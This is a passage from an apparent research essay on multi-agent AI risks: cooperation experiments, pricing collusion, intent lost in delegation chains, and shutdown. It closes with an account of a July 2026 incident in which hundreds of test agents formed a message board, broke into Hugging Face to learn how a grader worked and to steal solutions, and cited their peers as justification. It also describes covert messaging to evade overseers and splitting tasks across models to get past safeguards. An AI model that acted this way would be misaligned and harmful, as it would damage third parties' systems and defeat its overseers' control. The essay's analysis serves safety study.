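Two other risks concern how trouble spreads. *Network effects* are changes in a group caused by how its members are connected. In one experiment, a single doctored image could spread malicious instructions through a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If every infected agent infected one more at each step, twenty steps would reach a million. *Destabilising dynamics* come from agents that keep adjusting to one another. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

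*Selection pressures* determine which agents people keep and copy. In a game where successful strategies were passed on to the next generation of agents, Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined. *Multi-agent security* covers attacks that need several agents. One group of researchers succeeded less than 3% of the time when they tried to get a single model to write insecure code, but 43% of the time when they split the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them.

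The remaining factor, *emergent agency*, occurs when a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, systems that separately plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound. Emergent agency is the most speculative of the seven factors, and the only one for which Hammond and colleagues offer no case study.

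The list is useful for finding problems, but several of its examples involve faults that better alignment or security would fix. An agent that spreads malicious instructions, for example, is no longer obeying its principal. To test Critch's claim, we need experiments in which the agents do obey.

### Agents told to maximise their own points

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran experiments close to this in *CoopEval*. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own points in four games, each for two or three players.

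In one game, three players each get a point, which they can keep or put into a shared pot. The pot grows by half, and all three then divide it equally. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 1.5. A player who keeps the point while the others contribute gets 2. An agent always earns more for its principal by keeping the point, so three loyal agents all keep theirs, and each principal ends up with 1 instead of 1.5.

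Tewolde and colleagues compared the games on a scale where 0 is what players get if all of them act selfishly and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The average score was 0.07. Every recent model nearly always made the selfish choice, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored −0.13, worse than if everyone had been selfish, because other players took advantage of it.

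The recent models competently did what the researchers had asked, so this experiment shows more clearly than the others that faithful agents can harm the group. It is a very small version of the problem of the hundred firms. The researchers chose games that reward selfishness, so we can't infer from the result how often AI agents will face such choices at work. But it does show that current models, given an ordinary instruction to look after their own side, won't necessarily hold back for the sake of the others.

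Other failures look more like incompetence. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which choice was better regardless of what the others did, and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues also tested models on the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for each player as long as the others cooperate too. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better outcome, though it required no sacrifice from anyone. A more capable agent with the same loyalty would have done better for its principal and for everyone else.

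Some older experiments are harder to classify. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test of fifteen language models that shared fish, pasture or the capacity to absorb pollution. Even the best model avoided a collapse only 54% of the time. An agent that overfishes may be faithfully taking what it can before others do, but it also ruins the lake for its own principal, so it may have planned badly. In another 2024 study, researchers gave AI agents control of eight simulated countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts even when peaceful options were available. Real leaders would probably not have wanted this, so the study is weak evidence about agents that serve their principals well.

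### Whether better models cooperate more

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in a game much like the one with the shared pot, and found that those with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Tewolde and colleagues later found that recent models without reasoning were selfish too, which suggests that reasoning no longer separates selfish models from cooperative ones. They speculate that this is because developers now train nearly all their models on earlier models' written-out reasoning.

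In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found much more variation. He tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, which they played against each other and against fixed strategies. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Over ten rounds, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round games, but the figures aren't directly comparable because both people and models have more reason to cooperate when they will meet again.

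Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than the model's size or reasoning ability did. Anthropic's four strongest models each cooperated about 70% of the time, and its two cheaper ones about 40%. Google's rate rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's smallest models, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over several generations, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. So a model's general ability is a poor guide to how it will treat others, and a company that upgrades its agent may find that it negotiates quite differently.

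Repetition partly explains why Affonso's models cooperated so much more than Tewolde and colleagues' models. The instructions may also matter. The sample prompt that Affonso prints lists the rules and the points but doesn't tell the model to maximise points, so a model could reasonably treat fairness as welcome.

The last round separates the models most clearly, because nobody can punish a player who defects in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in that final round. Which model is better aligned depends on what the principal wants. If the principal wants as many points as possible, Gemini served its principal better, and Claude's generosity was a small failure of control. If the principal would be ashamed to win by defecting at the end, Claude served its principal better,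 and Gemini's defection was the failure. Developers could make groups of agents safer by training them to be generous, but a principal who only wants to win would then have a reason to choose a different agent.

### Contracts, mediators and memory

Tewolde and colleagues also tested ways to make cooperation in selfish agents' interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agents could sign a *contract* under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2. A lone defector then keeps only 1, and the other player gets 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 whatever the other agent does, while defecting earns 1.

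A *mediator* works without payments. Each agent can let the mediator choose for it, and everyone knows in advance what the mediator will do. It might cooperate on behalf of both agents if both hand over the decision, but defect for an agent whose partner refuses to do so. An agent can then agree to cooperate without the risk of being the only one that does.

When the same two agents meet repeatedly, they can also punish each other. In this experiment, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Two agents that always cooperated would expect 10 points each. If an agent defected in the first round and its partner defected in every round after that, the first agent would get 3 points, then 1 in each of about four more rounds, for an expected total of 7. In the final version of the experiment, agents got a new partner every round, along with a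 record of that partner's past choices.

They first measured the average result for all six models. Then they calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most points:

| Rule added to the game | Average result | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with a record of their choices | 0.32 | Not calculated |
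| New partners, with a record that also covers their earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition between models pushes users towards agents that cooperate when contracts or mediators are available, but eliminates any existing cooperation when there are no rules. Critch fears that competition will select for the companies with the least regard for people, and this calculation suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the rules under which they compete. The calculation covers only six existing models, though, and a developer might train a new one to exploit the rules.

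The better models were also better at using these institutions. With a mediator, both versions of Gemini and Claude scored about 0.86, while GPT-4o scored 0.24. More capable models seem better at recognising when cooperation is in their principals' interest, though they may not be more generous. Kosoy had hoped that aligned systems that were poor at cooperating could work out a better arrangement. These results partly support her, because the agents themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

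Reputation worked poorly, even though all the methods can in theory support full cooperation. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one with no history, which makes little sense as a strategy. Agents that deal with strangers in a large market would depend heavily on reputation, so this weakness could matter more there than in a two-player game.

The contracts also left some players much better off than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with wide variation, partly because it was sometimes too lenient with players that defected. If these had been real deals, a person with the Claude agent would have received about half as much benefit as a person with the Gemini agent. Sourbut and colleagues' warning about Pareto-optimal results applies here,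 because agents can stop wasting value and still divide it very unevenly.

A more serious limitation is that the experimenters' software enforced every contract. Two companies in one country can rely on a court to do this, but the two governments deciding whether to race have no such court. Even if their agents could draft a perfect treaty, it wouldn't help them much if neither side could enforce it.

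Talking alone is enough for the two cars on the narrow road, because each wants the other to know its plans. But in a prisoner's dilemma, an agent can promise to cooperate and then defect, and the promise doesn't change how many points either choice earns. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test conversation by itself. It might still help in practice if models tend to keep their promises, as people often do, but a principal who wanted the most points would prefer an agent that broke them.

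### When the agents get on too well

In all these games, the players themselves bear the loss, so they have good reason to accept a contract. Collusion is different because the agents and their principals gain from it and somebody else bears the loss.

German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. The algorithms adjusted fuel prices using data such as past prices, information about competitors and the weather. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adopting them raised profit margins by 28% in areas with two competing stations. The study compared pump prices with regional wholesale prices, so higher fuel costs don't explain the increase. Simple learning programs in simulated markets have similarly learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging any messages.

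Pricing agents built on language models also seem able to reach collusive prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses work by Fish and colleagues on whether these agents do so without being told to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes earlier findings that the agents do collude, that they may get there faster than older learning programs, and that rewording their instructions doesn't prevent it.

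Agents that charge customers high prices are succeeding if their task is to earn money for their firms, and making them more loyal would not lower those prices. A firm's owners might object if they thought the firm was breaking the law, but a breach of competition law usually requires an agreement, and there may not be one here.

Collusion may also be easy to disturb. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* presents a model in which collusion becomes harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others. Suppose two sellers each earn 5 a week by keeping prices high. One could earn 9 this week by undercutting the other, but both would then earn only 3 a week. For a seller that values each week at 80% of the one before, keeping prices high is worth 25 in total and undercutting is worth 21, so it keeps prices high. For a seller that values each week at only 50% of the one before,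 the totals are 10 and 12, so it undercuts, and the patient seller can't keep prices high by itself.

This supports Drexler's advice to use a variety of systems, at least in markets. But for the same reason, variety makes it harder for agents to cooperate when people want them to. An impatient agent would also be the first to break an agreement to protect a fishery.

Preventing agents from talking won't reliably stop collusion, since they may be able to collude without talking or hide what they say. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 hid a message from an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Both models are old. The researchers had asked them to hide the messages, so the experiment shows what such agents could do if they had a reason to.

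Giving customers their own agents might not solve the problem either. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. Shoppers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement. Part of the problem is that existing assistants are easy to fool, so better ones would help.

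The binding contracts that worked well in Tewolde and colleagues' games would also make collusion easier. Two sellers could agree that whoever cuts prices first must pay the other, which would remove the temptation that the impatient seller gave in to. Courts in most countries refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but agents that could enforce their own contracts wouldn't need a court. Someone other than the agents' principals therefore has to decide which agreements agents may make, because the principals profit from collusion.

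## Whether a person's intent survives a chain of delegation

Most of the agents in those games did harm because their principals wanted different things. In a delegation chain, every agent works for the same person, but most of them know only what the previous agent passes on. An agent can therefore follow its instructions and still do something the person had forbidden.

### Sending Amir's contract

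Suppose Ruth and Paul want to let their flat to Amir. Ruth tells her assistant to prepare a contract but send it only after Paul has approved the rent. She explains that Paul owns half the flat and hasn't made up his mind.

The assistant is an *orchestrator*, an agent that splits up a task and gives the parts to others. It sends a specialist contract-drafting agent a note containing the names, the address, a rent of £1,200 and the words "Paul's approval to follow". The specialist drafts the contract, treats the remark about Paul as a formality, and tells an online signing service to send it. The signing service checks that the request came with a valid key to Ruth's account, then emails the contract to Amir.

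Each handoff lost different information. The assistant had read Paul's email suggesting £1,300 but didn't mention it in its note. Ruth's limit on what the agents could do became a remark about something that would happen later. Her reason disappeared altogether, so the specialist couldn't know that Paul's answer might change the rent. The signing service recorded only that Ruth's account had sent the contract, not which agent decided to go ahead.

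### Three per cent at a time

If every handoff loses a little, a long chain could lose a lot. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook, give a simple model of this. Suppose each step loses a fixed share *e* of whatever intent has reached it. A share 1 − *e* survives the first step, (1 − *e*)² survives two, and so on. After *k* steps,

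*loss = 1 − (1 − e)^k*

If *e* is 3%, five steps lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%. If checks remove half of each step's loss, *e* falls to 1.5%:

| Steps | Loss without checks | Loss with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 14.0% |
| 20 | 45.6% | 26.1% |

Ten checked steps lose about as much of the person's intent as five unchecked ones, so shortening the chain may take less effort than checking it. If another agent does the checking, we also have to ask who monitors that agent, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out.

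To make a "share of the intent" concrete, suppose Ruth gives twenty instructions, and each has an independent 3% chance of being lost at every step. After ten steps, about five will be missing on average. The chance that all twenty get through the first step is 54%.

The calculation may overestimate the loss because it treats errors at each step as independent. Suppose all ten agents are copies of one AI model that always misreads a certain kind of instruction and gets everything else right. If 3% of Ruth's instructions are of that kind, the chain loses them only at the first step, so the total loss is 3% instead of 26.3%. But every other chain built on that AI model would lose the same kind of instruction, and a checker built on it would probably miss the error.

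Agents can also repair a loss. If each agent could read Ruth's original message as well as the latest note, the total might stay near 3% no matter how long the chain became.

A more serious problem is that the model counts all losses alike. If the assistant passes on ninety-seven words of Ruth's hundred-word message, it still drops an important condition if the three missing words are "not before Paul". People therefore need to measure which parts of an instruction are lost, as well as how much.

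### What goes missing in experiments

Several studies from 2026 measured what was lost between agents. The most ordinary case is in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can build and improve AI agents. An orchestrator delegated the coding to a sub-agent through two free-text fields, one for the task and one for the context. The orchestrator sometimes left out rules, answers from the people who wanted the software, or the finished program's required input and output format.

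This kind of loss affected 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%. The true rate is probably higher, because if a detail arrived after the sub-agent had written the code, the researchers counted it as a coding error. Most cases came from one task, a compliance review, whose description had no separate section on data formats. The affected compliance builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44, though some of the affected ones might have scored badly anyway.

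The 9.9% figure is the share of builds in which something went missing, not the share of the intent that was lost, and it covers only one step. It would therefore be a mistake to put it into the formula and predict a loss of 64.7% after ten steps.

Information also has to travel back up the chain. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) examined AI search systems in which one model plans and another looks things up. In one case, the planner requested GDP growth figures from the World Bank's website, but the second model couldn't open a page because the site blocks bots. Unless the second model reports such a failure, the planner may treat the figures as nonexistent. Delegating did help by keeping search results from filling up the planner's working memory.

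Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to a limit like Ruth's. In each trial, an AI reviewer read a business request and correctly identified a step that had to happen first, such as a security review before anyone shared a document outside the company. A model then wrote a handoff note, and an executor used the note to decide what to do, without seeing the full policy. The researchers ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations.

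The executor never took a forbidden action when the note kept the reviewer's finding intact. When the note left the problem for someone else to handle, the limit stopped being binding in 76.7% of trials, and the executor took a forbidden action in 60.8%. In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

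Another part of the study compared ways of shortening the reviewer's finding, with 48 trials of each:

| How the finding reached the executor | Limit lost its force | Executor took a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 100% | 54.2% |
| Compressed over several steps | 100% | 83.3% |
| Aggressively compressed over several steps | 100% | 79.2% |

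These figures come close to measuring loss by chain length, but they don't give a value for *e*. The multi-step versions also changed the note's wording and format, and one model simulated all the steps in a single response, so the figures don't show how much damage each extra step did. Sun and colleagues also told the executor to treat the note as authoritative and ignore mere caveats. An agent with more freedom to question the note might have done better.

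They also found a simple repair. They gave executors 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each note twice. The executors took a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Forbidden actions fell to zero when the researchers added four details to every note: that work had to stop, what was missing, who could provide it, and what to do in the meantime. Leaving out only the instruction to stop raised the rate to 7.0%, but leaving out any one of the other three details did not worsen the result, so a single percentage for lost intent would hide how much the effect depends on which detail is lost.

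A prompt to check for authorisation worked almost as well, cutting forbidden actions to 1.6%. But 95.3% of the notes were still damaged. Anyone who checked only the executor's final choice would have thought the handoff had worked, but the next agent to read the same note might not have had such a prompt.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tests something closer to a real chain. Each agent explored an unfamiliar world for one "life", then left its successor a note of up to 300 characters. Every model lost something along the chain, except in worlds that one agent could work out in a single life.

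Some rules took several lives to discover. An early agent might see a useful clue, not understand it, and leave it out of the note, so the later agent that could have used it never received it. Ruth's assistant made the same mistake with Paul's email about the rent. Allowing a longer note helped, but rewording the request for it didn't.

Most of the loss came from agents writing each note from the previous one. When agents wrote from the full record instead, still limited to 300 characters, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the worlds where it had been largest. These agents replaced one another rather than delegating, but the result suggests that compounding loss is largely avoidable. An organisation can keep the original request and the full history where every agent in the chain can look them up.

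An assistant sometimes leaves out context through carelessness, but it also withholds some to protect the user's privacy. Ruth, for example, may not want a contracts agent run by a company she has never heard of to read about her disagreements with her brother.

### Giving the next agent less power

Ruth can protect herself even if the notes are bad, because her assistant can give the specialist fewer permissions than its own. Suppose the assistant may read her email, draft contracts and send them, but it allows the specialist only to read Amir's application and draft a contract. Even if the specialist badly misunderstands the remark about Paul, the signing service will refuse any request from it to send a contract.

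*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) turns this into a formal rule. The set of things the second agent may do, σ₂, must be a subset of the first agent's set, σ₁, and so on down the chain, so no agent can have a permission that the one before it lacked.

To enforce the rule, Patil proposes a central service that issues every permission and refuses any that is too broad. The service is ordinary software, not a language model, so nobody can talk it into making an exception. Each permission also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an investigator can trace any action back through the fingerprints to the person who began the chain. Patil acknowledges that all this depends on somebody building the service correctly.

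Permissions don't preserve intent, though. Ruth wants someone to send the contract eventually, and whichever agent has that power could send it with the wrong rent. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a company's proposal for settling transactions between agents, gives the example of a travel agent that books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. The agent had permission to book and the payment was valid, but the customer can't use the tickets. Patil accepts this limit too. Software can enforce authority exactly, but it can only estimate whether a task described in ordinary language still serves the original purpose.

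Ruth can enforce some limits through permissions. For example, she could set up the signing service so that no contract goes out until both she and Paul have clicked to approve it. But the service can't check whether a tenant will be considerate to the neighbours, so that part of her intent still has to be passed on in words.

### Why one step is easier than several

Present authorisation standards work best when one person gives one agent access to one service. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews the standards as of April 2026. The most familiar is OAuth 2.0, which is used, for example, when an app requests access to your calendar. It assumes that a person is there to consent, and that the app then deals with the service directly.

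A newer method, called *on-behalf-of*, makes the single step more transparent by giving the assistant a digital token that lists Ruth and the assistant separately. This shows the signing service that the assistant was acting for her. If the assistant had reused Ruth's own token, the service couldn't have distinguished between them.

Problems start when the assistant passes the job to the specialist, which passes part of it to another agent. No widely used kind of token records the whole chain in a form that each service can verify. Services also describe permissions differently, so a program can't easily tell whether "manage tenancy" is wider or narrower than "send documents". If three companies run the three agents, their records may not match.

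Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no protocol in use can prove which person authorised a particular action at the third or fourth step of a delegation chain. A draft standard might eventually help, but its security section was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

Many organisations can't yet reliably trace what their agents do. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys, which don't show which agent did what. Only 24.4% could see everything their agents sent to one another.

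### Who answers for the last agent?

Better tokens would show who gave permission, but they wouldn't make any agent think about its instructions. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that agents themselves should take more responsibility. They borrow a term from the study of human organisations, the *zone of indifference*, which is the range of instructions that someone will carry out without really thinking about them. For example, an office worker will book a meeting room without asking what the meeting is for.

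For present AI agents, this zone includes almost anything that their safety training and standing instructions don't forbid, so a slightly wrong request can pass from agent to agent unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to query, then challenge the agent that sent it or ask a person. If the contracts specialist had done this, it would have asked whether it could send the contract without waiting for Paul's approval.

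An agent may be reluctant to ask questions. Aviation researchers found that junior crew members sometimes don't speak up when a senior pilot makes a mistake, and Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar from AI agents whose training has made them too eager to please. Agents could also ask Ruth too many questions. If she starts twenty tasks a day and ten agents on each task ask one question apiece, she will have two hundred to answer, and she would soon be saying yes without reading them. The proposal is therefore to interrupt people only when the stakes or the uncertainty is high.

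When something goes wrong, responsibility would normally pass up the chain, as it does with building contractors. If an electrician does bad work, the homeowner complains to the builder, who holds the electrician responsible. Similarly, Ruth's assistant would check the specialist's work, along with a signed report on anyone the specialist had hired. It wouldn't have to inspect those agents itself, but it would need good reason to trust the specialist's checks.

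This becomes less convincing as the chain gets longer, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get fresh authority from the person at the top. Firebreaks would need to be stricter before an irreversible action, such as sending a contract, than before one that only produces a draft.

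An AI agent can't pay compensation itself, so if it accepts liability, a company or insurer must pay. Tomašev and colleagues propose that, before starting work, agents put down a deposit that a dissatisfied customer could claim. Deposits can compensate for lost money and bungled contracts, but they can't cover a catastrophe, and Ruth's neighbours have no contract with anyone in the chain.

Asking the person at the top also has a weakness: if Ruth gets a request to approve the work of an agent six steps away, she may not know what she is approving. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain merely to take the blame for results they can't control. Critch and Krueger had suggested placing people at most levels of a hierarchy of AI systems, so that someone who understood the work could answer questions about it. They expected some institutions to leave these people out to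 go faster or to avoid accountability.

Tomašev and colleagues also call for *provenance records*, unalterable records of who delegated what to whom. If such a record included the notes themselves, Ruth could use it to find the step at which Paul's approval became a formality, but having it wouldn't get the contract back from Amir.

Companies would have to add a lot to existing systems before any of this could work. The paper points out that MCP, a popular way of connecting AI models to tools, doesn't natively let an agent pass on only part of a tool's powers. A2A, which agents use to communicate with one another, lets them report a task as completed but has no standard way to attach proof. Tomašev and colleagues present a framework, not an experiment, so we don't yet know how many mistakes it would prevent. They also expect agents to skip expensive safety checks to compete on price and speed,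 unless the checks are compulsory.

### Agents that make other agents

So far, Ruth's assistant has hired agents that already existed, but it could also create one. In 2020, Critch and Krueger asked whether a system's purpose would pass to its *descendants*, meaning the systems it creates and the systems those create in turn. A purpose is *heritable* if the system's own actions and the combined actions of its descendants both serve that purpose. They compared this to a company whose subsidiaries, and any companies the subsidiaries set up, all stick to the parent's mission.

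"Create" is used broadly here. It covers a system deliberately building another one, a person using the system as a tool to build one, and the system producing one by accident. Suppose a laboratory has an automated system for training AI models, and the system has never harmed anyone. If somebody uses it to build AI that humanity can't survive, then human survival was not a heritable purpose of the training system, however well it had followed its instructions.

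Narrowing permissions gives only partial protection, because it restricts a new agent only when the agent uses services that check its permissions. The new agent could be more capable than its creator, and it might find ways to act without those services.

Critch and Krueger presented two approaches as open research problems. Engineers could design systems that never create descendants, or they could try to show that a system's descendants will keep its purpose. For the first approach, they would need to define what counts as creating a system. Writing a complete AI program surely does, but it is less clear whether suggesting an improvement to an engineer does. The second approach is harder still, and a method that preserves a good purpose might work equally well for a harmful one.

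### Switching off the whole chain

If Ruth discovers that something has gone wrong, she will want to stop the agents. Critch and Krueger warned that a safe way to shut down each agent might not be a safe way to shut down the group. A hospital can manage if one doctor stays at home, but not if all of them do. Stopping only some of the agents can also be dangerous. A pilot normally does nothing wrong by taking off, but would be reckless to do so while the air traffic controllers were on strike.

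Suppose one of Ruth's agents cancels the flat's old insurance while a second agent buys a new policy. If she stops only the second agent, the flat will soon have no insurance. The same happens if she stops both agents after the cancellation but before the purchase, even though each stops exactly as its maker intended. To avoid this, someone has to know that the two jobs belong together and either let the agents finish both or reverse the cancellation.

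Critch and Krueger also asked what it would mean to shut down a system that had already sent a copy of its code to another system. They listed these problems but left the research directions to others. Engineers know how to shut down parts of a computer network, but mostly when those parts follow fixed rules. AI agents may behave in ways that nobody specified.

A newer proposal by Tomašev and colleagues could make the hospital problem worse. If an agent behaves suspiciously, software would immediately cancel permissions throughout its chain. That would work well against a thief, but it could also stop an honest agent halfway through replacing the insurance. They suggest that agents regularly save their progress so that others can take over, which would help if a replacement were ready in time.

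Cancelling permissions may not stop everything immediately. In Patil's design, agents must get clearance for every high-risk action, so an agent can take no more of these after its permission is cancelled. For medium-risk actions, agents check their permissions only at intervals, so an agent that checks once a minute and sends ten messages a second could send another 600 before it stops.

Ruth may not even have the power to turn the agents off. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes between ending an agent's authority to act for someone and ending its operation. Ruth can withdraw her authority, but only the company that runs an agent can switch it off. If five companies run the agents in her chain, no single company can switch them all off.

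### Is this a new problem?

Much of this problem is the familiar one of getting a single agent to do what a person wants. A person or agent who writes a misleading note or ignores an obvious doubt has done a bad job. *Lost in Delegation* points out that models also add unsupported information to search queries when no other agent is involved, and that training might fix this. If every agent wrote good notes and asked sensible questions, Amir probably wouldn't have received the contract. Christiano could fairly count this as a reason to improve individual agents first.

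But the experiment on limits also shows why testing each agent separately isn't enough. The reviewers always found the problem, and the executors never took a forbidden action when the finding reached them intact. A company that tested them only separately would have found no failures. It also has to test the handoff, preferably by comparing the chain's result with that of an agent given the full record.

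Accountability and shutdown are new problems in a stronger sense, because even a perfectly loyal specialist couldn't solve them. It can't prove to the signing service that its authority comes from Ruth if the service can't read the proof, and it can't stop safely if it doesn't know what the other agents are halfway through doing. Companies have to agree on common tokens, records and shutdown procedures, and the first to adopt them will benefit little until others join.

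Delegation chains only partly support Critch's argument, however. Unlike the hundred firms, the agents in Ruth's chain have no conflict of interest, and nobody profits when her instructions get distorted. Her case is closer to that of the patient with the huge medical bill, and companies have a reason to fix such failures when they hurt their own customers.

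## Whether failures of agent groups come from flaws in single agents

A developer that runs thousands of agents on its own computers can repair or stop them all, unlike the companies behind Ruth's chain. If the agents do harm, the developer needs to know whether fixing each one would have prevented it, or whether the harm came from combining them. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI calls the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

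### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

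Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't allow a break-in. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks left a note on a shared internal service asking for ideas. Other agents replied, and within a few hours more than fifty were using the service as a message board.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records over six days. Their report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

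Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they concluded from a paper about the test that a grader would read their records and reject any flag obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks.

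OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to steal. The two accounts are largely compatible, because most agents seem to have given both kinds of reason. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The difference matters a little, because a stolen solution would help only agents with that task, while a way to fool the grader would help every agent on the board.

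### The case for blaming each agent

The simplest explanation is that every attacker did something it should have refused to do. The instructions allowed an agent to attack only one program, by one route. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but continued. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human about any of the misconduct, and none tried.

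The same tendency had appeared before any group formed. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open. It attacked an internal service to try to reach the internet. The first message asking other agents for help came four days later, so at least one agent had overstepped its limits without encouragement from the others.

OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to rewards in training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents became increasingly likely to probe systems they should not have accessed.

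Persistence made this worse. Agents rarely gave up on a task, and the longer they could work, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An agent that had reported a task as impossible would have had no reason to look for the board.

OpenAI also has some evidence that changing each agent would help. After the incident, it measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during the same kind of test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents in these experiments could read messages from hundreds of others that were already breaking the rules.

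Making each agent a hundred times less likely to misbehave may not be enough when there are many agents. Suppose one agent in a hundred would start an unauthorised message board, and a developer runs 20,000 of them. About 200 would try. If the developer reduces the chance to one in 10,000, it should still expect two attempts, and the chance of at least one is 86%. The agents would probably also be less willing to join a board, so it might stay nearly empty, but that depends on how much the other agents' behaviour affects an agent's willingness to join.

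### What the agents did for one another

The opposing explanation starts from the fact that hardly any of the attackers worked out for themselves how to get into Hugging Face. One agent found and posted working passwords, and later discovered how to read private files. After a second agent confirmed and shared this discovery, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The proportion taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

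The group also had organisers. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this organiser. Some agents looked for others with little time left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing. One agent recruited this way still had a very large budget and wondered whether it was giving up its own chance for the team. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed that the sacrifice was "rational".

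An agent working alone couldn't have done this, since it would have lost its run and had nobody to tell about the result. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that even a single very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. They also say that agents wasted effort and got in each other's way, and that by 13 July the group had not found a general way to fool the grader.

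Some agents used other agents' behaviour to justify their own. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* highlights this line and the agents' habit of calling themselves a "swarm".

The other agents' opinions sometimes had the opposite effect. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher to request private data. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. This restraint was limited, since members of the same board were breaking into other people's systems, but it shows that an agent's choice could depend on what its peers told it.

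### An experiment that would separate the explanations

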